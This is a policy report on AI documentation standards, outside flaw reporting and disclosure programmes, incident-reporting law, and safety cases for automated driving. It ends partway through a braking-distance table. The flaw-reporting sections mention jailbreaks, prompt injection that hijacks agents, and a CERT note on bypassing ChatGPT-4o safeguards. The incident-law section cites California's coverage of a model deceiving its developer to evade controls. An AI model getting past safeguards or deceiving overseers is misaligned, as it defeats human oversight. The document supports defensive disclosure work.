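EU data protection law generally prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to detect and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council replaced this exception with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers companies that use high-risk systems and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. An employer in the EU can now use such data to look for bias in screening software it bought, but the article creates no obligation to test beyond the existing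 duties of high-risk providers.

The company may process the data only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. It must restrict access, give other parties none, use strong privacy protections such as replacing names with codes, and record why it needed the data. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.

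These rules protect people, because a leaked list of applicants' religions or illnesses could do great harm. But they also make good testing harder. The ban on access by other parties seems to leave little room for an independent auditor to work with the raw data. And a provider that deletes its test data after correcting a bias will have to collect new data to check whether the bias has returned in the next version of the model.

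## What should the documentation of a model contain?

Documentation should let someone who did not build a model decide whether it suits their purpose. They need to know what the model is for, what data it was trained on, how well it did in tests and where it fails. NIST's July 2026 draft on public-facing documentation covers all of this but requires very little of it. The law sometimes requires more, but usually does not require that it be published.

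### From datasheets to system cards

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Timnit Gebru and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets manufacturers supply with electronic components. It would explain who collected the data, how they did it and which uses to avoid. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to trained models. The proposed model card was a page or two long and covered the model's intended use, its data and its test results, both on average and for each demographic group.

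Leading developers now often publish a system card instead of a model card, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 in March 2023. System cards can run to more than a hundred pages and mostly report safety tests, some of them run on the model together with its filters. Developers use the two terms loosely, so readers can't rely on a card's title to tell what it contains.

### NIST's two templates

Amironesei and Dunietz propose one template for datasets and one for models. Each base template has only broad fields, and "profiles" add detail for particular contexts. Their draft includes a default profile for each.

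| Field | Dataset: base | Dataset: default profile | Model: base | Model: default profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Conditionally recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Conditionally required | Optional | Conditionally required |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Required | – | – |
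| Design | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | – | – | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Conditionally required | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Conditionally recommended | Optional | Recommended |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

Identifying descriptors are the name, version and other details that show which dataset or model the document describes. Composition and provenance covers what a dataset contains and where it came from. Evaluation includes risk analyses as well as test results. Governance means the policies and reviews the provider followed. "Conditionally" means the duty depends on the circumstances. For example, the default profiles require a licence if outsiders can use the dataset or model on specific terms.

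If a provider discloses something covered by a field in the base templates, that information must go in that field, and unrelated material must stay out. A buyer comparing models would then know where to look for test results and notice if that field was missing.

Anyone can write a profile, which can add fields or make optional fields required but cannot weaken the base template. For instance, a profile for medical datasets would probably require a privacy policy, while one for astronomical images would not. A provider claiming conformity must state whether the claim refers to the base template or a particular profile.

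The draft's default profile for datasets is stricter than the one for models. If a dataset has at least one intended task, the provider must explain how it checked that the data are suitable, whereas a model's provider is only advised to report test results. However, when a model's documentation describes its training data, the provider can relax the dataset requirements for anything it does not know or cannot reveal. The dataset requirements are therefore weakest for buyers of commercial models, because the developers often keep their training data secret.

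NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025) reports that NIST's original topic left open the possibility of covering whole systems, and that stakeholders showed substantial interest in them. Amironesei and Dunietz write that NIST left systems out partly because current practice is immature and partly because it found no principled way to include some of the components around a model, such as a filter on a chatbot's answers, and exclude others. The second reason is a fair one for a narrow first standard, but the narrow scope means that a chatbot's documentation need not mention its filter.

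NIST took comments on the draft until 16 September 2026, according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST will send a revised version to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in SC 42. If INCITS/AI proposes the project and SC 42 accepts it, the text will go through the usual consensus process, in which NIST expects to be "just one voice among many". An international standard is therefore probably years away, and its requirements could be quite different from the draft's.

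### A model card for an invented model

Suppose a company sells hospitals a model called Wren 2.1, which estimates the risk that a discharged patient will be readmitted within 30 days. The company fills in every field of the base template.

| Field | Entry | What a hospital still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Wren 2.1, released 3 March 2026; predicts readmission within 30 days | How it differs from version 2.0 |
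| Intended use | Helping nurses choose which adults to telephone after discharge; unsuitable for children | Whether the calls prevent readmissions |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Yearly licence; no resale | Whether the hospital may publish its own test results |
| Design | Decision trees that use 140 items from a patient's record and give a risk from 0 to 100% | Which 140 items |
| Training | 410,000 discharges from six US hospitals, 2017 to 2022 | How those patients compare with its own |
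| Evaluation | 72% sensitivity and 80% specificity at two other hospitals, flagging risks above 20%; 15% of patients were readmitted | Results by age, sex and ethnic group |
| Maintenance and monitoring | The company checks accuracy every quarter | How large a drop would lead to an update |
| Governance | A clinical safety board approved the release | Whether the board is independent |

A hospital can work out from this card's evaluation entry that about 39% of the flagged patients in the test were readmitted. If only 8% of all its own patients are readmitted, it should expect the share among flagged patients to be nearer 24%, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. It could then decide whether its nurses have time for that many unnecessary calls.

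But the company could delete every row except the first and still conform to the base template. The default profile also requires a short description, a version number for the document and the licence terms, but no test results. It makes results for separate groups, robustness tests, outside evaluations and confidence intervals optional, so even a provider that follows all its recommendations could omit them.

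Amironesei and Dunietz deliberately kept the base template loose because it has to suit every kind of model. They expect profiles to be more demanding, and they note that a conformity assessment scheme can turn a profile's recommendations into requirements. This approach is reasonable, but a buyer could learn little more than a document's format from a bare claim to "follow the NIST template", so buyers should ask which profile the provider used.

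### What the law requires

The legal duties differ from the NIST draft mainly in who gets to read the documents.

| Documentation | Subject | Main readers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST templates | Any dataset or model | Anyone | Voluntary draft |
| AI Act technical documentation | High-risk AI systems | Authorities and assessors | Duty begins in December 2027 or August 2028 |
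| Model documentation form | General-purpose AI models | Authorities and companies that build on the model | Voluntary way to meet a duty that began in August 2025 |
| US source attributes | Predictive tools in certified health record software | Selected users of the software | Requirement ends on 28 December 2026 |

Under Annex IV of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must write technical documentation that describes the system's design, data, human oversight and cybersecurity, and its accuracy for the specific groups on which it is meant to be used. The documentation must also include dated and signed test reports and a plan for monitoring the system after sale. Annex IV therefore covers whole systems, which the NIST draft leaves out. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years and show it to authorities on request. It must also give customers instructions for use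 that cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and maintenance, but customers have no general right to see the full file.

Providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many purposes, have separate duties to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on the model enough information to use it properly. Models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from these two duties unless they pose a "systemic risk". The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, includes a form that covers both duties and marks who may receive each item. For example, a company building a chatbot would learn what inputs the model accepts and what kinds of data it was trained on, but only authorities would learn how much computing power and energy the training used. The code only encourages providers to consider publishing some of the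 form, but the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of its training content.

The US rules on source attributes applied only to predictive tools that developers supplied as part of certified health record software, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The rules would have covered Wren 2.1 if it came with a hospital's record system. Since January 2025, developers have had to make 31 attributes available for each tool. These include who paid for it, which patients it is meant for, and how the developer validated it and will maintain and monitor it, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the rules' repeal. Some of these, such as the source of funding, are optional in NIST's default profile. The Office of the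 National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification programme, finalised the repeal on 26 October 2026 and also dropped the requirement that developers apply risk management to these tools.

### What developers actually disclose

Liang and colleagues (2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models. Most of the heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently. They were least likely to complete the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, even though users usually need to know where a model might fail.

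The best evidence on the largest companies is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores each company out of 100. Its indicators cover the resources used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. For the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information, with some help from an AI agent. The companies could then respond and clarify their practices.

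| Company or group | Score |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell in 2025, and Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has deteriorated. The size of the fall is misleading, partly because four of the 13 companies were new to the index and all scored below average. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, which removes roughly half of the apparent drop. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the researchers also changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, so a company could lose points without disclosing any less.

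Some of the decline reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

The most common gaps concern training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their test data. This omission is serious because a model that has already seen the test questions can score well without being able to solve new ones. NIST's default profile also has no separate field for this overlap.

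Publishing a model's parameters for anyone to download does not guarantee that the model is fully documented. The five developers of such "open-weight" models did better on average than the other eight, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

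The index measures how much a company discloses, not how good its model is, so IBM's score of 95 is no evidence that its model is safer than one from Anthropic or Google. The scores also cover models from 2025, when the main EU duties were only just beginning to apply.

### Trade secrets, misuse and upkeep

Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A detailed list of data sources or training methods could help a competitor copy a model. This argument is much weaker for test results and known failures, which would be little help to a competitor building a model. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and Wan and colleagues found that such companies were consistently more open, so IBM may have more to gain from disclosure than a company that sells to consumers.

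Disclosure can also help attackers. Amironesei and Dunietz point out that evaluation results can be useful both to people choosing a model and to people trying to misuse it. A developer can reduce this risk by leaving out some details, for example by reporting that 3% of attempts to get past a filter succeeded without publishing the wording that worked. The EU form reserves sensitive details for authorities, which protects secrets but prevents independent researchers from checking those details.

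Detailed documents are harder to keep current, and a developer that updates its model every month may be tempted to leave the old test results in place. Amironesei and Dunietz advise developers to document as they work and to show clearly when they last updated any information gathered after release. Their default profile also recommends a log of incidents for models already in use, but makes reports on performance after release optional.

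Such reports can matter more than anything a provider could write at launch. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six US states, AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, but the approval rate rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI had not approved. These figures became public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the records through a lawsuit, as Nonalgorithmic recounts.

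### Does documentation change what users do?

ONC removed the source attributes partly because clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients. It also argued that they discouraged investment and that algorithm safety was a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. When it proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

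A large majority of public comments on the subject opposed the removal. Some commenters pointed out that the main readers were hospital staff who buy AI tools and check their safety. That seems right to me. Few passengers read an aircraft's maintenance records, but the records are still worth keeping. Healthcare Dive reported when ONC adopted the original rule that it gave access only to "a limited set of identified users", so counting how many clinicians opened the information was a poor test of its value. A better test would be whether hospitals rejected or restricted tools because of what they read. If they rarely did, ONC's case for the removal would be much stronger.

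There is little direct evidence on this question. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and found that this was moderately associated with more downloads. This suggests that people notice documentation, but more downloads do not mean better choices, because a good card should sometimes persuade a reader not to use a model.

Documentation may also influence the people who write it. Amironesei and Dunietz argue that staff often behave differently when they expect others to see their decisions. A team that must publish results for each ethnic group has a reason to measure them before release. The effect is plausible, but it depends on publication being compulsory, since a team could otherwise omit embarrassing results.

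From 28 December, a US hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contracts. A large hospital group can probably insist on them, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers. Hospitals could strengthen their bargaining position by writing a shared profile of the NIST template that makes the attributes compulsory, and buying only from vendors that conform to it.

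## How should a flaw found by an outsider be reported?

A provider's own tests cover only the problems it thought to look for, so users and independent researchers often find others. The usual practice in software security is to report a problem privately, give the maker time to fix it, and then publish. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed adapting this practice to general-purpose AI, with a standard report, legal protection for researchers, and better ways to pass reports to every affected company. Some of these measures existed by late 2026, but a researcher who finds the same flaw in several companies' models usually still has to contact each company separately.

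### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

A flaw is a property of an AI system that can cause harm or break the system's stated policy. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to breach security, for example to read private data. An incident is an event in which a system caused or nearly caused harm. A chatbot that gives wrong drug doses has a flaw but not a vulnerability. If someone takes the wrong dose and falls ill, that is an incident.

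Definitions of an incident vary. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) counts an event as an incident only if it has already led to harm, loss or a policy violation. The draft international standard on incident reports, ISO/IEC 25870, also includes near misses. What counts as a security incident is also unsettled. In a talk on the AI Incident Database, McGregor argued that it is a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it is not supposed to serve. On this view, the same answer could be a security failure in one company's chatbot and normal behaviour in another's.

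### How software security handles vulnerabilities

Two international standards describe coordinated vulnerability disclosure. ISO/IEC 29147 covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, including how it receives reports and publishes advisories. ISO/IEC 30111 covers the vendor's internal work of verifying the report, deciding how urgent it is, and developing and releasing a fix. If several vendors are affected or one does not reply, the finder can ask for help from a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University.

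A confirmed vulnerability often gets a CVE identifier, a unique number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list, so that everyone can refer to the same problem. Many also get a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the weakness and how much this would damage confidentiality, integrity and availability. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for valid reports. Research cited in *FLARE-AI* found that disclosing vulnerabilities greatly sped up the release of patches.

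### Why AI flaws fit this system badly

An ordinary software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the same steps, but a model's outputs vary from run to run. If a flaw appears in 6% of answers, an engineer who tries ten times has a 54% chance of missing it (0.94¹⁰ ≈ 0.54). Companies also sometimes update hosted models without showing users a version number, so the model an engineer checks may not be the one the researcher tested.

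Many serious flaws are unrelated to security. Software that unfairly rejects job applicants may not compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability, and its CVSS score would then be zero however many people it harmed.

One flaw can also affect many developers. If several products contain the same faulty software library, a coordinator can look for products that list it among their components. Component lists don't show a weakness that several companies' models learned independently from similar data.

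Finally, a flaw may have no patch, because retraining can make a bad answer rarer without eliminating it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that some companies give this as a reason for refusing reports. Google, for example, warns in its policy that fully mitigating jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) "may be completely infeasible".

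Because of such problems, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes a separate process for flaws in machine learning models, modelled on the one for vulnerabilities. The 2025 proposal develops this idea for general-purpose AI.

### The proposed report, with an invented example

In Icelandic, "hálf átta" literally means "half eight" but refers to 7:30. Suppose a teacher in Reykjavik notices that a chatbot keeps scheduling her "hálf átta" meetings for 8:30, which is what "half eight" means in British English. She sends 200 requests to each of three companies' models and finds the error in 140, 90 and 12 of the answers.

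Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list what a standard report should contain. The teacher's might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Models from companies A, B and C, with versions, used through their websites |
| Time | 3 to 5 November 2026 |
| Description | The model reads "hálf átta" as 8:30 instead of 7:30 |
| How to reproduce it | All 200 requests and the answers |
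| Policy violated | All three companies list Icelandic as a supported language |
| Tags | Icelandic; scheduling; no known harm |
| Frequency, with 95% confidence interval | A: 70% (64–76%); B: 45% (38–52%); C: 6% (3–9%) |

The frequency field matters most for company C. Its engineers can use it to calculate that they need about 49 requests for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. Without the reported frequency, they might send ten requests, see nothing and close the report.

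Researchers would have to follow rules of engagement. The teacher should use her own account and invented meetings, and stop when she has enough evidence. In its existing policy for security research, for example, Anthropic allows only actions "minimally required" to prove that a vulnerability exists, forbids harmful ones such as deleting data, and asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication with the company.

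In return, each company would run a disclosure programme that accepts safety and trustworthiness flaws as well as security ones. The teacher could report anonymously and still discuss the problem with the company's engineers, which is hard to do by ordinary email. The company would also offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against her unless there is evidence she broke the rules.

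The last part of the proposal is a Disclosure Coordination Center. The teacher would send it one report, and it would forward copies to A, B and C. It could also notify app developers, data suppliers, websites that host models, and government agencies. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how recipients could subscribe to tags, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". The developer of a calendar app built on A's model could then get the report even if the teacher had never heard of the app. The centre would also set the date of publication and handle requests for more time. It could publish this flaw quickly, because an attacker would gain almost nothing from it.

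Suppose company A retrains its model, repeats the 200 requests and finds 4 errors. The flaw's frequency has fallen from 70% to 2%, but it still occurs. The company should keep the requests and run them on every later version, because further training could make the error more frequent again.

### What a reporter meets today

The closest thing to the proposed centre is FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting tool. It had a public demonstration version when its developers described it in 2026. It starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The teacher would answer "no" to all three and get the form for hazards, which can have up to 30 fields, only six of them required. She could then download the report or choose which developers, databases and agencies should receive it.

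Without such a tool, she would face forms that differ widely. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found between 4 and 20 required fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and only two included a question about whether the flaw was already public, information that recipients consider critical for setting priorities.

Companies might also refuse her report. Piao and colleagues found that 36% of 264 AI vendors had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Those policies were much more welcoming to some kinds of report than others.

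| Type of problem | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false output) | 1 | 6 |

The Icelandic error most resembles a hallucination, so most of these companies would probably exclude it from their policies. Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the same vendors and found that most incidents concerned the content of outputs, while the policies concentrated on technical vulnerabilities.

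Some programmes have since broadened. OpenAI (2026) launched a Safety Bug Bounty in March for problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It includes hidden instructions that hijack a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. Other flaws may earn a reward if they lead directly to user harm and have a clear remedy, but the programme excludes ordinary jailbreaks.

If company B applied the same 50% rule to the teacher's report, it could reject an error that affects nearly half of all such requests. A high threshold is sensible for rationing rewards but poor for deciding which reports to read, since a company can accept a report without paying for it.

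Outsiders mostly report jailbreaks through restricted programmes. In 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many dangerous requests, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). OpenAI has a similar bounty for biological risks, but participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Secrecy is easy to justify when the details could help someone make a weapon, but it also means that developers of other models may not learn about a jailbreak that works on theirs.

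### Safe harbour and its limits

Researchers can break a company's terms of service without doing anything malicious. Cohen and Sherrets, in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, point out that these terms often ban "automatic data collection". If the teacher used a script to send her 600 requests, a company could argue that she had broken that ban.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reported in February 2025 that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluators. Piao and colleagues found that 67% of disclosure policies mentioning AI had some kind of safe harbour clause, compared with 18% of policies that didn't mention it. Both findings can be true because a clause that covers security research may not protect someone who tests for bias or wrong answers.

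The bug bounty platform HackerOne introduced a broader version, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, in 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers over authorised research and to support them if third parties bring claims, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Adoption is voluntary, and a company's promise cannot bind prosecutors. The US Department of Justice has said since 2022 that it will not prosecute good-faith security research under the main computer crime law, but HackerOne's chief legal officer says this does not necessarily cover all AI research.

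Some evidence is illegal to hold, regardless of what a company promises. Possessing sexual images of children can be a crime, even if a model generated them during a test. FLARE-AI therefore blocks such reports and directs the user to the appropriate authorities. Only one of the 12 systems in the survey gave guidance on this problem.

Companies may worry that a safe harbour would protect attackers who claim to be researchers. The proposal limits this risk by withdrawing protection from anyone who breaks the rules of engagement, such as a thief who copies customers' data. The teacher would also know in advance what she was allowed to do.

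### CVE, CERT/CC and public databases

The CVE Program is extending its work to AI, but mainly to the software around models. Its AI working group has drafted a playbook on when problems such as prompt injection should get a CVE identifier. According to CVE Board minutes, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications, not in models. The chipmaker Nvidia goes further in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, arguing that failures such as adversarial prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but don't fit the CVE definition.

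This is a reasonable way to keep the list useful, since an identifier should help people find and fix a particular product. But it leaves many model flaws without a common reference number. If three researchers reported the Icelandic error under three names, nobody could easily tell that they had found the same flaw.

CERT/CC has been more flexible. Its *Vulnerability Notes Database* includes a January 2025 note on a way to bypass the safeguards of ChatGPT-4o, a chatbot rather than a conventional program. Several public databases accept a wider range of problems. The AI Vulnerability Database covers ethics and performance as well as security, and the AI Incident Database collects cases reported in the news. Neither can show how often a product fails, because both depend on someone noticing and reporting a problem.

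### Legal duties to report incidents

A developer that receives a report of a flaw usually has no general legal duty to pass it on. Reporting duties mainly begin after something has gone wrong. The table leaves out sector-specific rules, such as those on vehicle crashes and medical device malfunctions.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | Postponed in practice for most systems |
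| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Icelandic error would qualify only if it caused something much worse than a missed meeting.

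Because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules, Article 73 will presumably have little practical effect on stand-alone systems before December 2027. The European Commission has published draft guidance and a reporting template for the article.

Article 55 already requires providers to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Under the Commission's template, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies less reluctant to file one. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the Commission was questioning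 OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The scope of the reporting duty is still unclear. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, questioned whether the Act required a report that OpenAI submitted. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concluded that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. Regulators cannot rely on every company to report anyway to be safe, though any company can.

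SB 53 has a narrower scope, covering "critical safety incidents" such as a death or injury caused by loss of control over a frontier model. It also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers generally have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also requires the state to let members of the public submit reports, so a researcher can warn the state without going through the developer.

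A common format would make reports under these laws easier to compare. The working draft of ISO/IEC 25870, a standard planned for completion in October 2027, had 36 data elements when Garris presented it at a NIST workshop in May 2026 (*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*). The standard will not specify which incidents to report, who must report them or who should receive the reports. NIST plans two separate pieces of work, one on attacks against AI and the other on harm from misuse or malfunction (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

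The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation by an industry body, warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. The concern is fair, but Article 73 of the AI Act already addresses it by allowing an incomplete first report and a fuller one later.

### Too many reports, and dangerous ones

An easier reporting process will attract more bad reports. Someone could submit the same jailbreak 50 times with slightly different wording, or ask a chatbot to write plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. Software security already has a related problem. At a July 2026 forum on vulnerabilities discovered with AI, the CVE Program (2026) heard that the growing number of vulnerabilities was adding to the work of checking and fixing them.

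Requiring evidence is the best defence. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which is for AI companies that find bugs in other people's software, requires reproducible evidence and validation by a human. A flaw programme could ask for the prompts, the number of attempts and the number of failures. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024, participants in a trial of flaw reporting had to submit statistically valid reports, and an independent panel settled disputes. The trial shows that this can work at an organised event, though a public programme would receive reports from people with much less guidance. Longer forms discourage honest reporters, so it makes sense to require little at first and ask for more if a report looks promising.

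Publishing a flaw can also help attackers, especially if it affects several companies' models and only one company has fixed it. A coordination centre could delay publication until the others had fixed it too, but telling more companies makes a leak more likely. If ten recipients each have a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance that at least one does is about 18%. A central store of unfixed flaws would be a target for hackers, a risk FLARE-AI avoids by not keeping copies.

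Publication cannot always wait for a fix, because some flaws may never be fixed. A centre could set a deadline, extend it for good reason, and then publish what the flaw does and how often it occurs, while withholding the exact prompts. Users could then avoid relying on the model for tasks the flaw affects. The Frontier Model Forum runs private channels for sharing information on jailbreaks and other threats, but these do not warn the public.

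## How is an automated driving system shown to be safe enough?

An automated driving system steers, brakes and watches the road by itself, at least in some conditions. Its manufacturer cannot test-drive it far enough before launch to prove that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers do. The rules that governments adopted at a UN forum on 24 June 2026 therefore require a safety case instead of setting a crash rate that the system has to beat. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

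### Why road miles are not enough

Road deaths are rare per mile driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock put the US rate at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show that their rate was no higher.

Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−Fn) when F is tiny. For 95% confidence, n must be large enough that a fleet with death rate F would have only a 5% chance of covering the distance without a death:

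e^(−Fn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05)/F ≈ 3/F.

At the human rate, n is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

The figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. If one death occurs, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. Even cars with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because they would have only about a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. If the true rate were 20% below the human one, Kalra and Paddock found that a trial would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Injuries are easier to study because they are much more common. About 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than the reported human one.

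The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes, as Strigini points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025. If a developer updates the software after 200 million miles, those miles count for the new version only if someone can show that the update made no relevant difference. Showing this by driving could take many millions more miles. Strigini still thinks the RAND conclusion is right for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven, so developers need other kinds of evidence.

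### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so engineers learn more from situations where something could go wrong. They begin with the operational design domain, the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. A driverless taxi's domain might be the streets of one city with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day or night, but not in snow.

A scenario is a short piece of traffic within that domain, such as a car cutting in from the next lane. Engineers describe it with parameters, for example the two cars' speeds, the gap between them, how sharply the other car moves over and how slippery the road is. Five parameters with ten values each give 100,000 versions. A simulator can run them all, while a test track can reproduce perhaps a few dozen. Driving on public roads helps reveal situations that nobody thought to include.

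Simulation results are still subject to statistical uncertainty. If engineers simulate 100,000 cut-ins drawn at random from a realistic range and the system avoids every collision, they can be 95% confident, by the same formula, that it would collide in fewer than about 3 in 100,000. Simulation also lets them concentrate on the hard cases. If only one cut-in in 1,000 is dangerous, simulating 100 dangerous ones replaces about 100,000 cut-ins on the road. But this works only if the simulated cars and sensors behave like real ones and the engineers know which cases are dangerous.

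It is also hard to tell when a set of scenarios is complete. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle regulations, the European Commission has proposed guidance on the UN rules under which assessors could judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills tested, the types of scenario and compliance with traffic law. The Commission acknowledges that none of these is enough by itself.

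Definitions also affect coverage. In May 2026 an expert from the group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Some other experts asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects. They agreed to discuss the proposal later, and noted that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists.

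### A cut-in under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that drive on motorways and similar roads while a human stays ready to take over. Because this domain is narrow, the regulation can define some scenarios precisely. One model in its guidance describes a competent and careful human driver in a few numbers. Once another car has drifted 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes take another 0.6 seconds to reach full force, a deceleration of about 7.6 m/s².

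Suppose an automated car is travelling at 100 km/h when another car doing 64 km/h begins to move into its lane. The gap closes at 10 metres per second until the automated car brakes. The table shows how much of the gap the model driver would use up.

| Stage | Time | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Starting to brake | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking force builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
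| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | about 2.8 s | about 21 m |

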